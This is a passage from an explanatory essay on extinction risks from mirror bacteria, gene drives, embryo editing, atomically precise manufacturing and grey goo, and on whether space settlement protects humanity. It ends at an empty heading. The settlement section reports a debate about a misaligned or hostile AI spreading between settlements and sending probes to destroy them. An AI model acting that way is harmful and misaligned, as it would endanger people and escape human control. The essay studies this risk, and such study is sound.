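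The scientists who issued the warning agree that creating mirror life would be extremely hard. They said the ability to do it was probably at least a decade away, and two of them later wrote in Think Global Health that it could take 10 to 30 years. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, 2026) gives the same range, while the experts at the British meeting largely agreed on "at least decades". These estimates overlap, and all of them depend on breakthroughs whose timing nobody can predict. A danger 30 years away would still fall within the lifetimes of most people alive today.

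It is also uncertain how harmful a mirror bacterium would be. The mismatch that hides it from the immune system might also prevent it from attaching to the body's cells or poisoning them. According to the Government Office for Science, nobody knows how these two effects would balance. The bacterium might still do harm just by growing, as a tumour does. Zhu adds that the sugar chains on bacteria are less uniform in their handedness than proteins or DNA, so the immune system might respond more strongly to a whole mirror bacterium than experiments with single molecules suggest. Researchers could test part of this with harmless mirror molecules, without building anything that reproduces.

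The most detailed objection comes from ecology. In *Ecological constraints to mirror life*, Pla-Mauri, Maull and colleagues mathematically modelled competition between mirror and natural organisms. The modelled mirror organisms generally struggled because they could use too little of the available food and natural organisms outcompeted them for the rest. The researchers conclude that mirror life is "highly unlikely" to establish itself widely.

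*Comment on "Ecological constraints to mirror life"* (Agashe, Binder and colleagues, 2026), some of whose authors had signed the original warning, replies that the conclusion depends on how bacteria die. Suppose that in a pond, for every 100 ordinary bacteria, 100 new ones appear each day and 100 die, 80 of them killed by viruses and predators. For every 100 mirror bacteria, only 40 new ones appear because food is short, but 20 die because viruses and predators leave them alone. They would grow in number by 20% a day and double in about four days. If viruses and predators killed mirror bacteria just as easily as ordinary ones, 100 would die for every 40 that appeared, and they would soon vanish.

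These numbers are invented, but the preprint's models give the same pattern. Many of them assume that handedness does not affect the death rate, and in those models mirror bacteria fail. When the models include predators that eat only natural bacteria, mirror bacteria can invade. Pla-Mauri and colleagues regard this as a special case, while Agashe and colleagues argue that such deaths are common in surface waters, active soils and the bodies of animals. The reply seems strong on this point and makes invasion plausible in some places, but it does not show that a real mirror bacterium would find enough food there, let alone spread everywhere.

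Both sides have some stake in the debate. Ornes reports in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* that Kevin Esvelt, who co-wrote the warning, has had Open Philanthropy funding since 2019 for work on biological dangers including mirror life. Zhu has been trying since 2016 to build a mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, and he thinks it would greatly speed up the search for new drugs.

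The sharpest practical disagreement is also about the ribosome. Hardly anyone defends releasing a mirror bacterium, but people disagree about how early research should stop. Adamala and colleagues would ban work aimed at creating mirror bacteria and prevent the production of a full mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins, but leave most research on mirror molecules unrestricted. Some scientists would stop earlier, at the ribosome. Zhu considers a moratorium on basic research premature and suggests waiting until someone assembles an ordinary living cell from its parts. He thinks there would still be time to regulate after that, because a mirror cell would be much harder to make.

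RAND takes the opposite view in a strategy summarised in Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*. According to that summary, there are few reliable early warning signs, and containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds. Zhu's checkpoint would come before then, which partly answers this worry. However, it relies on governments agreeing on rules quickly after the checkpoint, and on no laboratory working in secret. Stopping earlier seems to sacrifice little, since WHO foresees few benefits from mirror organisms that chemists could not get in other ways.

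### Decisions in 2025 and 2026

Several official bodies have responded to the warning, so far with advice, not binding rules. The British meeting in January 2025 recommended preventing the development of mirror organisms that can reproduce, but warned that stopping all research on mirror biology would make it harder for Britain to manage the risks. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on creating mirror organisms, and several charitable funders said they would not pay for such work, according to Wikipedia's *Mirror-image life*.

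In September 2025 scientists met in Washington for a workshop that produced the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026). Speakers disagreed about the threat and said important evidence was missing, including evidence on how well mirror cells could compete in nature. One suggested that making a mirror ribosome might be a limit research should not cross, while another thought it too early to settle on ways of reducing the risk. The participants did not try to reach a consensus.

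The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life*, published in March 2026, went further, calling the risks of self-replicating mirror life "extraordinarily high" and proposing a global forum to agree on red lines well before anyone can create it. Researchers and regulators met again in Singapore in September 2026.

### Gene drives

A parent normally passes a given copy of a gene to about half of its offspring. A gene drive is a genetic element that copies itself from one chromosome to its partner, so nearly all the offspring inherit it. It can therefore spread through a wild population even if it harms the animals that carry it. Researchers hope to use gene drives against the mosquitoes that transmit malaria, which kills about 600,000 people a year. In 2018 a team at Imperial College London reported that a gene drive had wiped out caged mosquito populations within 7 to 11 generations.

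Gene drives are much more an ecological danger than a plausible cause of human extinction. A drive used as a weapon against people would spread very slowly. If it began with one person and every carrier had two children who both inherited it, the number of carriers would double each generation. Reaching everyone alive would take 33 doublings, or roughly 900 years, and doctors could find the drive with a genetic test long before then. A drive that destroyed an important pollinator or crop could cause serious harm sooner, but people eat many species, and a drive normally spreads only among organisms that breed with one another.

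### Heritable changes to people

Casgevy changes only a patient's blood cells, so the patient's children do not inherit the change. Editing an embryo would alter nearly every cell, including those that later become eggs or sperm. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists condemned the experiment as reckless, and a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years.

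Heritable editing could let families avoid passing on a severe disease, although many can already do this by testing embryos and choosing an unaffected one. A mistake could cause extinction only if nearly everyone adopted the same harmful change before anybody noticed the harm. This seems very unlikely, because human generations are long and many people would refuse. A more realistic worry is that fashionable edits could reduce the genetic variety that helps some people survive a new disease.

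People might also change so much over many generations that their descendants would no longer be the same species. By the strict definition, humans would be extinct when the last unaltered person died, even if nobody had died early. Palaeontologists call this pseudoextinction, because the lineage continues as a new species. It would not necessarily be an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense, since intelligent life would survive and might flourish. People who value minds, relationships and culture might see it as humanity maturing, while those who value the human species itself would consider it a loss. If altered people killed or sterilised the rest, however, it would be extinction by violence, whatever happened to the survivors.

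### Defences

Companies that make DNA can screen orders by comparing each one with a list of dangerous sequences and checking who the customer is. Many large companies do this voluntarily, but most countries do not require it by law. In a test reported in 2024, 36 of 38 companies sent researchers fragments of a dangerous virus. Screening also does not cover laboratories that make their own DNA, and it works poorly against dangerous sequences that are not yet on the list. It is most useful against people with limited skill and would do little to hinder a state.

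Some countries now try to detect outbreaks early by sequencing genetic material from sewage and travellers, which could reveal a new pathogen before doctors recognise the disease. This surveillance is still patchy, and most programmes look for known pathogens. According to the Government Office for Science, current methods would miss mirror life because they detect only molecules of natural handedness. *Circularly polarised luminescence (CPL) as a contingency assay for 'mirror life' bio-hazards* (MacKenzie, Black and Pal, 2026) proposes an optical test to fill this gap, and describes the threat as unlikely but severe.

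Vaccines can end a pandemic, but they take time to develop and distribute. The first RNA vaccine against COVID-19 took about 11 months from the publication of the genome to emergency authorisation, and many countries waited much longer for supplies. An international effort aims to cut the development time to 100 days, but a fast-moving disease could infect most of the world's people in less time than that.

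Protective equipment can work even when nobody has identified the pathogen. A well-fitted respirator that stops 95% of particles cuts the amount a person inhales by a factor of 20, and it would filter a mirror bacterium as well as an ordinary one. Reusable respirators can last for months, so a government could store enough for the workers who supply food, water and power, but few have done so on that scale. Respirators do not prevent infection through food or wounds, and nobody can wear one all the time, so they would be a better defence against an airborne epidemic than against a mirror bacterium that had settled permanently in the soil.

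## What could atomically precise manufacturing bring, and how could it cause extinction?

Researchers can measure much of what genetic engineering does because it already exists, but they have to judge the benefits and dangers of atomically precise manufacturing (APM) from calculations and small experiments.

### From molecules to finished products

In ordinary chemistry, chemists choose the ingredients and conditions, and molecules drift in a liquid or gas until they collide. In APM, tiny machines would instead hold each reactive molecule and steer it into place. Drexler calls this mechanosynthesis.

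One such machine would be too slow to make anything large enough to hold. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> atoms. At a million atoms a second, roughly the rate Drexler proposed in his technical book *Nanosystems* (1992), a single machine would need about 1.6 trillion years to place them. Drexler thought a factory could make a one-kilogram object in under three hours, which would take about five million billion machines working at once. Rintamaki (2024), in *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems*, says Drexler's robot arm contains four million atoms, so all those arms together would weigh less than half a gram.

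The arms would make tiny parts, and larger machines would join them in stages. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, 2004) describes an arrangement in which eight half-metre blocks form a product one metre wide, and each of those blocks is formed from eight quarter-metre blocks. Each stage doubles the width, so about 30 stages would lead from a nanometre (a billionth of a metre) to a metre.

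Drexler at first imagined swarms of microscopic machines building things together. According to the Foresight Institute, a non-profit he co-founded, later analysis favoured a desktop factory about the size of a microwave oven, which would turn pure industrial chemicals into finished goods. Such a factory could also make the parts for another one. The institute's *The Spiral of Capability* estimates that making a product would take about as much energy as burning an equal mass of wood or coal releases. These figures come from people who favour the technology, and nobody can check them against a working factory.

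Most of what companies sell as nanotechnology is not APM. Examples include sunscreens with very fine particles and what a 2004 article in The New Atlantis called "stain-free nano-pants". The American government's National Nanotechnology Initiative uses "nanotechnology" to mean work with matter at roughly 1 to 100 nanometres. Its 2015 budget was over $1.5 billion, but Open Philanthropy's 2015 review found no focused effort to develop APM.

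### What it could bring

If a factory could make almost anything from cheap chemicals, the largest benefits might come from things people already know how to make but can't afford in large enough numbers. Drexler and Pamlin's *Nano-solutions for the 21st century* (2013) lists efficient solar panels, carbon-neutral fuels, very light and strong materials for vehicles, and water filters. Steven Umbrello and Seth Baum's *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology* (2018) adds machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. It cites an estimate that building enough of them would take an industry no larger than today's car industry, and that running them would use about 1% of the world's energy. APM might make both the machines and the energy cheap.

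The most ambitious hopes are medical. Devices smaller than a cell might repair damage that surgeons can't reach, including some of the damage that comes with ageing. This would take much more than the ability to build the devices, because researchers would also have to work out what to repair.

Umbrello and Baum doubt that the wealth from atomically precise manufacturing (APM) would do as much good as the technology's supporters expect. An extra dollar is worth less to a rich person than to a poor one, and the world will probably be richer by the time APM arrives. People who lost their jobs to the new factories might become poorer, and an authoritarian government might use the new wealth to strengthen its control.

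### The dispute between Drexler and Smalley

The best-known critic of APM was Richard Smalley, a chemist who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon. In a 2001 article for *Scientific American*, he argued that to control a chemical reaction, a machine would have to control every atom near it, using a separate "finger" for each. The fingers would be too fat to fit into the space because they would also be made of atoms. He thought they would be too sticky as well, so an atom might not let go of a finger in the right place.

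Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would move whole reactive molecules, whose atoms stay bonded to their neighbours without anything else holding them. He pointed to the ribosome, which builds proteins precisely without fingers.

In the exchange of letters printed in Rudy Baum's *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (2003), Smalley agreed that something like a ribosome could do precise chemistry. But he thought the example counted against Drexler, because ribosomes and enzymes work in water, and biology cannot make steel, copper or a crystal of silicon. He argued that Drexler's machines could make little besides the materials of living things if they needed water, and would need a kind of chemistry that nobody knew if they did not.

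Drexler answered that conveyors and positioning devices would do the job that water does in a cell. They would bring the right molecules together at the right angle and keep the wrong ones apart. Smalley was not persuaded. He thought that pushing two molecules together would usually produce the wrong reaction, and that the reactions that would work reliably were likely to make up "a very, very short list".

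Smalley's argument about fingers does not seem to be a good objection to what Drexler proposed. His claim about water was also too strong, since chemists carry out many precise reactions without it and some enzymes work in other liquids. Drexler wrote in 2004 that he had found no scientist willing to endorse that claim, according to Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*. But the worry about the short list is serious, and only experiments can answer it. The ribosome shows that a molecular machine can build precisely with soft materials in water, but not that a machine made of something like diamond can build precisely in a vacuum.

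### What later reviewers thought

In 2006, the National Academies published a review of the National Nanotechnology Initiative that Congress had requested, with four pages on APM. According to Open Philanthropy's reviewers, the committee did not identify any specific error in Drexler's calculations, but it thought nobody could reliably predict the speed, efficiency, error rates or range of reactions that APM machines would achieve. It recommended funding experiments.

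If a machine misplaces one atom in a million on average, only about 37% of its million-atom parts will be perfect. If it misplaces one in a billion, 99.9% will be. A factory might tolerate or discard some faulty parts, but whether it works at all could depend on its error rate, which nobody has measured.

Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering had been more dismissive in 2004, when they reported finding no evidence in the scientific literature that such machines were possible. They gave the subject about two pages and relied heavily on the exchange between Drexler and Smalley.

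Open Philanthropy's reviewers interviewed five people in 2014 and 2015, most of whom found some form of APM plausible in principle. The physicist Philip Moriarty thought it would work only with a limited range of materials. Another physicist, Richard Jones, doubted that anyone could get from soft, watery machines to hard, dry ones, though he could not rule it out. Drexler and Chris Phoenix, co-founder of a group that studied the technology's effects, thought a version with serious risks might be possible within a decade if people agreed on a route and paid for it. The others expected it later. The review relied a good deal on Drexler's views, and its author, Nick Beckstead, had worked with him.

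80,000 Hours quotes more recent guesses by the researcher Ben Snodin, who put the chance that advanced nanotechnology is possible in principle at 20–70%, a wide range that mostly reflects how little anyone knows. Snodin put the chance that it will arrive by 2040 at 4–5%, but called this guess unstable.

### Protein design, DNA and single atoms

Some researchers are working toward atomic precision using biological molecules that fold or assemble themselves, while others use microscopes to move atoms one at a time.

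Protein design has advanced fastest. Drexler suggested in 1981 that engineers could begin by designing proteins and use them to build better machines, though nobody could then predict how a new protein would fold. David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing proteins by computer, and in 2025 Anna Lauko and colleagues reported enzymes designed from scratch to split a common type of chemical bond. AI now does much of this design work. But designed proteins still work in water and are far too flexible for the machines described in *Nanosystems*.

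DNA is easier to design with, because its letters pair predictably. In a technique called DNA origami, short strands fold a long one into a chosen shape, and a small test-tube reaction makes about a trillion copies at once. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (Shvydun, Bristot and Sato, 2024) describes boxes, gears and rotors made this way, and early work on drug delivery. A typical flat piece has about 200 points where a chemist can attach something else. These points are on average about 7 nanometres apart, the width of several dozen atoms, so the technique is still much coarser than placing each atom.

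Microscope tips are far more exact. In 1990 a team at IBM used one to spell the company's name with 35 xenon atoms. Xenon hardly bonds to anything, so it was more relevant to APM when a Japanese group used mechanical force in 2003 to remove single silicon atoms from a surface and put others in their place. In December 2025 the Australian company Silicon Quantum Computing reported a small quantum processor based on nine phosphorus atoms. Its engineers positioned the atoms by using a microscope tip to strip hydrogen from chosen spots on a silicon surface, where phosphorus could then attach.

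These devices are essentially flat, and making them is slow. Rintamaki, who is sympathetic to Drexler, lists five milestones on the way to APM: any mechanosynthesis, a three-dimensional structure, a motor, an assembler that can build more machinery, and an object large enough to see. In 2024 he thought researchers had clearly reached only the first. Nobody has yet combined the speed of biological assembly with the precision and hard materials of the microscope work. Pamlin's 2013 claim that only the speed of a nanotechnology revolution was still in question now looks premature.

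### The replicator in the bottle

Drexler illustrated the most famous danger with an example in *Engines of Creation* that Freitas and Merkle reprint. He imagined a replicator of about a billion atoms, floating in a bottle of chemicals and able to copy itself in 1,000 seconds, roughly as fast as bacteria do in good conditions. In ten hours, the number of replicators could double 36 times, reaching about 69 billion (2<sup>36</sup>).

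If their atoms are mostly carbon, 69 billion of these replicators would weigh only about a milligram. The danger would come later, as they kept copying themselves.

| Doublings | Time | Combined mass |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | 10 hours | About 1.4 milligrams |
| 66 | 18 hours | About 1.5 tonnes |
| 106 | 29 hours | More than the dry mass of all life on Earth |
| 138 | 38 hours | More than the Earth |

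The last row is impossible, and Drexler pointed out that the chemicals in the bottle would run out long before then. The calculated rate of copying holds only while every replicator has all the materials and energy it needs, and outside the bottle replicators would have to find these themselves.

In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators* (2000), Freitas found that heat was the most important physical limit on replicators that fed on living things. He assumed they would use about 100 million joules to transform each kilogram. All life on Earth has a dry mass of about 1.1 trillion tonnes, so transforming it would release roughly 10<sup>23</sup> joules. If this happened in a day, the replicators would give off about ten times as much heat as the Earth absorbs from the Sun in that time. Freitas calculated that replicators working slowly enough to warm the planet by only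 about 4°C would need around 20 months.

Energy also limits the replicators. Dry plant matter releases only about 20 million joules per kilogram when it burns. On Freitas's assumption, they could not get enough energy from what they consumed and would have to collect sunlight too. With Foresight's lower estimate of the energy needed for manufacturing, they might finish in four or five months for the same warming.

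The replicators would also have to travel. Once a patch of them had used up the material in the middle, it could grow only at its edge. If the edge moved at one metre a second, it would take more than seven months to reach the other side of the world. Wind and ocean currents could carry some replicators much faster, as they carry dust and spores.

Freitas concluded that people could detect every kind of outbreak he examined early enough to respond, for example by using satellites to look for unexplained heat. This is a strong argument against a sudden catastrophe that nobody notices, but it is weaker if a designer who knows about the satellites makes the replicators copy themselves slowly, or spread thinly before they start consuming much. People would also need a way to destroy the replicators after finding them, and nobody has built or tested such a defence.

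Such a replicator seems physically possible. Bacteria are kept from consuming the world by competitors and predators that evolved alongside them. A machine that no organism could digest might escape these limits, as some biologists fear mirror bacteria would. Drexler suggested in 1986 that artificial plants with leaves no more efficient than the solar cells of the time could out-compete real plants.

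### Accident and deliberate release

People call the runaway version of this danger "grey goo". In the popular account, a small laboratory mistake lets a replicator escape, and it consumes everything. Drexler came to think that this could not happen by accident, because an ordinary nanofactory would lack nearly everything an escaped replicator needs.

Phoenix and Drexler argued in *Safe exponential manufacturing* (2004) that a factory made of tiny machines does not need to move about, live on natural materials or evolve. It could help to make another factory without containing any machine that copies itself. If it were cut off from its supply of purified chemicals, it would stop, like a printer without ink. An escaped replicator would have to carry its own chemical plant, power supply and complete instructions inside a body smaller than a cell. Nobody would add all this by mistake, and it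 would make the factory less efficient. They therefore wanted a ban on building anything like a dangerous replicator, but they thought ordinary weapons made with APM were the greater danger, because these would be easier to build and armies would pay for them.

This argument seems convincing for accidents with a mature factory. It is less convincing for the research leading up to one, since an experimenter might build a self-copying machine as a short cut. Even then, a machine that depended on special ingredients would be unlikely to survive outside the laboratory.

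Someone could still build a replicator on purpose. In his interview with Open Philanthropy, Phoenix thought it likely that somebody would eventually try. Umbrello and Baum reply that few people want to destroy all life, and that those who do are unlikely to be able to. The history of Aum Shinrikyo supports this. But it would take only one capable group to finish the design. If that group published it as a data file, anyone with an unrestricted factory might be able to use it. Drexler suggests selling only factories that can make a limited range of products, excluding weapons. This could stop most people, as long as nobody worked out how to remove the restriction.

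Grey goo, a replicator that consumed the living world, would overcome obstacles that keep most other dangers from causing extinction. It could reach islands, and people in a bunker would have no crops or animals to return to. It would probably kill everyone if it happened and nobody stopped it, but it is one of the least likely dangers.

### An arms race

Cheap weapons are a more ordinary and probably more likely danger. Open Philanthropy's reviewers guessed that the most worrying products would include new kinds of drone, and easily made centrifuges for enriching uranium, which would make nuclear bombs easier to build.

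The speed of production makes the problem worse. Drexler estimated that a set of factories could double its own capacity in less than three hours. With enough materials and power, 30 doublings would take about three and a half days and multiply capacity by a billion. Power might not be much of a limit at first, since Foresight's estimate implies that building a million tonnes of equipment would take roughly as much energy as the world's power stations generate in two hours. Designing and testing the weapons would take longer, but a country could do much of that before it had a factory.

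In such a race, a rival's existing weapons would matter less than those it could make within a week, and inspectors could not easily count weapons that exist only as designs. A government that fell slightly behind might expect to be helpless soon, and its rival might want to stop it from catching up.

For example, suppose a government thinks it has a 60% chance of surviving a war that it starts now, but only a 20% chance if its rival attacks after pulling ahead. If the chance of a later attack is *w*, the government's chance of surviving if it waits is 1 − 0.8*w*. Striking now looks better whenever *w* is above 50%. The rival may reason the same way, which makes an attack more likely and gives both sides more reason to strike, even if neither wants a war.

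Umbrello and Baum think people exaggerate this danger. Only about ten of the world's 200 or so countries have built nuclear weapons, and only two of those entered an open-ended arms race. They also expect states to use APM mainly for precise weapons, because armies increasingly prefer them to weapons that destroy whole cities. If precise weapons became cheap enough, nuclear powers might feel able to give up their warheads.

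Precise weapons might do less damage, but states came to prefer them when they were expensive and few countries had many, so that preference may not predict what states would do with almost unlimited numbers. Umbrello and Baum also say, correctly, that biological weapons never led to a comparable arms race, but the Soviet Union still built an enormous biological weapons programme.

Even a terrible war fought with these weapons would probably leave survivors. To cause extinction, somebody would have to keep hunting people in remote places after the war was decided, or release something that spreads by itself. Cheap machines could make such a search possible, but hardly any government would have a reason to order it. An arms race therefore seems more likely to cause a global catastrophe than extinction. It could also end with one government in permanent control of everyone else, which might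 be an existential catastrophe without killing many people.

### Adding up the effects

Umbrello and Baum asked whether APM would do more good than harm overall. They wrote its total value as a sum:

*V* = *G* + *ε* + *M* + *Σ* + *A* + *S* + *X*

| Term | Area | Judgement | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| *G* | Material wealth | Positive, probably modest | Cheaper goods, but people may already be fairly rich |
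| *ε* | Environment | Positive, very large | Cheap solar power and removal of carbon dioxide |
| *M* | Military affairs | Tentatively positive | Nuclear disarmament, against better-armed terrorists and rogue states |
| *Σ* | Other surveillance | Unclear | Could prevent attacks or help a dictatorship |
| *A* | AI | Negative, perhaps large | Faster computers could leave less time to make AI safe |
| *S* | Space travel | Positive and large, but not urgent | Lighter and cheaper craft |
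| *X* | Everything else | Unknown | Effects that nobody has thought of |

They tentatively concluded that the total was positive, mainly because climate change is a large and well-established danger that APM might nearly eliminate. They did not quantify any of the terms, which they considered too complex and uncertain, and the sum leaves out interactions between the effects. They acknowledged that the conclusion could reverse if the risks from terrorists or AI proved relatively large.

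APM's environmental benefit was the main reason for their verdict, and that benefit has probably become smaller. In 2018 they wrote that solar power could not yet compete with fossil fuels in most of the world. Solar panels have since become much cheaper without APM, and the later APM arrives, the less climate change it can prevent.

Their decision to leave grey goo out of the sum because it is so unlikely is also questionable. They count the welfare of everyone who will ever live, and elsewhere they argue that unlikely events deserve attention if the stakes are high enough. By that reasoning, even a very small chance of losing the whole human future could outweigh a modest gain in wealth. They could still be right to ignore grey goo if the chance is small enough, but they would need at least a rough estimate to show this. 80,000 Hours reaches no verdict on whether developing APM would be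 good or bad, which seems safer.

### Is it too early to study this?

Some philosophers think ethicists should not discuss APM at all. Alfred Nordmann made the case in *If and Then* (2007). He described how a writer begins with "if this technology ever became possible" and a few pages later, without having defended the "if", discusses the consequences as if they were on their way. Nordmann thought this made unlikely technologies seem credible and took attention away from the ones people were developing. Shvydun and colleagues, who work in the field, similarly complain that speculation about extreme outcomes has had little effect on how the technology has developed and has neglected intermediate steps such as DNA origami.

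Umbrello and Baum reply that APM is less speculative than it looks, pointing to ribosomes, which assemble proteins, and to scientists' ability to move single atoms. They add, following the philosopher Rebecca Roache, that a technology is easiest to steer while it is young. Once thousands of people have built careers and companies on it, they will resist restrictions, even if it turns out to be dangerous. But people also know least about a technology when it is young. Umbrello and Baum also think the size of the stakes can justify studying unlikely outcomes.

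The argument about steering a young technology is the best of these, but it assumes that early discussion steers in a useful direction. The history of "grey goo", the scenario of runaway replicators, casts doubt on that. According to the Foresight Institute, Drexler's own description of the scenario became a major reason why many scientists would not take his proposal seriously. They did not want to be blamed for dangers they considered impossible. The discussion may have slowed the technology, but it did little to make it safer.

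Nordmann's worry about wasted attention is less serious because APM gets little attention. 80,000 Hours cites Snodin's estimate that the equivalent of about one person was working full-time on nanotechnology strategy in 2022, and suggests that at least two or three people should be.

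## Would interstellar travel make extinction less likely or more likely?

A replicator or a mirror bacterium that spread throughout the living world might leave no refuge on Earth. Some writers therefore propose interstellar settlement as a safeguard, while others expect it to create worse dangers than it removes. Both views depend heavily on how far apart the stars are.

### Distance and energy

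In November 2026 Voyager 1 became the first human-made object to reach one light-day from Earth, the distance light travels in 24 hours. According to IBTimes UK's *NASA's Voyager 1 Hits Historic One Light-Day Milestone*, this took more than 49 years. Proxima Centauri is more than 1,500 light-days away. At a tenth of the speed of light, or 30,000 kilometres a second, a craft would reach it in 42 years, and its first message home would take another four years.

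A craft of mass *m* moving at speed *v* has a kinetic energy of

*E* = (γ − 1)*mc*<sup>2</sup>, where γ = 1/√(1 − *v*<sup>2</sup>/*c*<sup>2</sup>)

and *c* is the speed of light. At a tenth of light speed this comes to 4.5 × 10<sup>14</sup> joules per kilogram. A ship of 1,000 tonnes, a little over twice the mass of the International Space Station, would carry about as much energy as the whole world uses in eight or nine months. It would have to get rid of all that energy to stop at the other end. A rocket would need much more to begin with, because it has to accelerate the fuel that it will burn later.

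A light sail avoids the fuel problem because the laser that pushes it stays behind. Light carries momentum, so a laser beam can push a thin mirror through space, but only weakly. A beam of 100 gigawatts, roughly the output of 100 large nuclear reactors, pushes a perfect mirror with a force about equal to the weight of one adult. The mirror and its cargo can together weigh only a gram or two if they are to reach a fifth of light speed within minutes.

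### Breakthrough Starshot

In 2016 the investor Yuri Milner announced Breakthrough Starshot, a plan to send such probes past Proxima Centauri, and pledged $100 million towards it. Lasers on the ground would fire for about ten minutes at a sail some four metres wide, and would have to stay on target over a great distance. *Project Setu* (2026), a design study, describes a beam that follows a 2-gram probe for several million kilometres, more than 12 times the distance to the Moon.

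Starshot seems never to have received most of the money. Scientific American's *How a Billionaire’s Plan to Reach Another Star Fell Apart* reports that the group led by Philip Lubin, the physicist whose work inspired many of the details, received less than $200,000 over eight years. The project's director told the magazine that it was "on hold". Benford (2026), in *Starshot Is a Success (Part I)*, objects that the project paused in 2024 and that nobody has cancelled it. Benford, who led the sail team for several years, estimates that the first phase cost about $25 million. That phase was meant to find out whether any problem made the idea hopeless, and he says none did. The two accounts conflict less than their titles suggest, since Scientific American also reports that the teams found nothing technically wrong with the basic plan, and Benford accepts that their solutions are still concepts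 that need experiments.

The laser array is the hardest part. According to Benford's *Starshot Is a Success (Part II)* (2026), it would combine 100 million small lasers, and its size and power would be about 100,000 times beyond present capabilities. At the current price of $100 per watt reported in Scientific American, the lasers would cost $10 trillion. The price would have to fall to a few cents per watt. The goal is to send back 100 kilobytes of data, less than a typical phone photograph. The probe could not slow down, and would be moving fast enough to cover the distance from the Earth to the Sun in about 42 minutes.

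Norder, Keşkekler and Norte (2026), in *High-Power Laser Drives Motion in Ultra-thin Photonic Crystal Lightsails*, describe pushing a reflector 2 millimetres wide and 200 nanometres thick with a laser about 3% as intense as Starshot's would be. The reflector moved 1.75 micrometres, roughly 10,000 times further than previously measured for a single-layer reflector of this type. But within milliseconds, heat was bending it more than light was pushing it. Their simulations suggest that a temperature difference of only about 8°C is enough to make it buckle. They expect worse buckling in space because the test was run in air, which carries away some of the heat.

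People are much further from making the journey. *SpaceX Puts Mars Plans on Hold to Prioritize NASA Moon Effort* (AIAA, 2026) reports that SpaceX has put off even the Mars mission it had planned for this year. *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?* (Gottlieb, 2023) cites an estimate that building a Mars colony able to feed a million people would take at least a century. *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (Stone, 2025) quotes a forecast from the site Metaculus, where the median prediction for the first interstellar mission was 2248, with at least a 25% chance that it would come after 2500.

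### Probes that copy themselves

Distance would matter less if a craft could build more craft when it arrived. Armstrong and Sandberg's *Eternity in six hours* (2013) argues that a civilisation able to spread between stars could also spread between galaxies with little more difficulty. People in one solar system would send a probe to every galaxy within reach. Each probe would make copies of itself from local materials and send them to the other stars in its galaxy. Armstrong and Sandberg think humanity could probably launch such a project in the foreseeable future. Their main point was that if spreading is this easy, the absence of visible aliens is harder to explain.

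The six hours in the title are how long the Sun takes to give off enough energy for the launches. At its present rate of energy use, humanity would take about 13 billion years to use that much. The amount is modest only for a civilization that has already surrounded the Sun with solar collectors. Nobody has built a self-copying probe of any kind either. Even if probes filled the galaxy, they would not prevent human extinction unless they carried people or could grow them from stored cells or genetic information.

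### Safety in numbers

Gottlieb argues that settling space would protect humanity. The argument is similar to the one for isolated groups on Earth, except that a single catastrophe is even less likely to reach every settlement in space.

Suppose there are ten settlements, counting Earth, and each has a 10% chance of dying out in a given century. If their fates are independent, the chance that all ten die out is 0.1<sup>10</sup>, or one in ten billion. If there is also a 1% chance of a disaster that kills everyone everywhere, the total risk is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1<sup>10</sup>, which is just over 1%.

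| Settlements | Chance that all die out, if independent | With a shared 1% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10.9% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 1.0% |

Nearly all the benefit comes from the second and third settlements. No number of additional ones can bring the total below 1%.

Some shared risks are easy to miss. If the 10% mostly reflects doubt about whether people can raise healthy children away from Earth, every settlement beyond Earth may fail for the same reason, and nine settlements would protect against extinction little better than one.

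The figure of one in ten billion also applies only to the first century. If each settlement's risk stays at 10% a century and nobody replaces the ones that fail, there is about a 95% chance that all ten will have failed within 5,000 years. For the protection to last, people would therefore have to found settlements at least as fast as they lose them. Constant risk is a doubtful assumption, since a new settlement would probably be in more danger than one that had lasted for centuries.

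### Which dangers would settlements share?

Volcanic eruptions, asteroid impacts and nuclear wars would normally affect only one planet. A disease would be unlikely to survive a 42-year voyage unnoticed. An exploding star could harm several neighbouring systems, but not a whole galaxy.

Ord wrote in *The Precipice* that misaligned AI would probably affect every settlement if it affected one. He said the same of vacuum collapse, a hypothetical change in the laws of physics that would spread at the speed of light. Gottlieb largely agrees about AI, and concludes that settlement can remove only the part of the risk that settlements do not share.

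Rendall (2024), in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, is less sure about AI. He is responding to the philosopher David Thorstad, who argues that settling space is unlikely to lower extinction risk enough to support the longtermist case for making that risk a priority. Rendall points out that an AI transmitted by radio needs somebody to receive it. Some settlers would leave Earth for religious or moral reasons, or to preserve humanity, and they might refuse all contact or use their own advanced AI to keep signals out. If there were many settlements, only a few would have to survive for humanity to have a long future.

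A commenter called titotal replied that a hostile AI would not need a receiver, because it could send a killer probe far more easily than people can send a colony. Rendall thought that an AI would need strange motives to hunt down hermits on distant worlds, and that defenders would have the advantage. Titotal's reply seems stronger within the solar system, since a present-day craft can reach Pluto in about ten years. Rendall's view is more plausible between stars, but an AI spreading in search of materials could destroy a settlement without looking for people.

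Rendall also suggested that some settlements might fall back to stone-age conditions and still last a long time. Another commenter, Kai Williams, doubted this because people on another planet would probably need technology at least as good as today's to survive. That seems right for any world without breathable air.

Settlement may also come too late. If the risk of extinction is 20% per century, humanity has about a 61% chance of lasting until 2248 but only an 11% chance of lasting another 1,000 years. Widely scattered settlements may well keep the risk low once they exist, as Rendall argues. But if humanity is unlikely to last long enough to build them, Thorstad could still be right that settlement will not rescue the longtermist case.

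### Refuges on Earth

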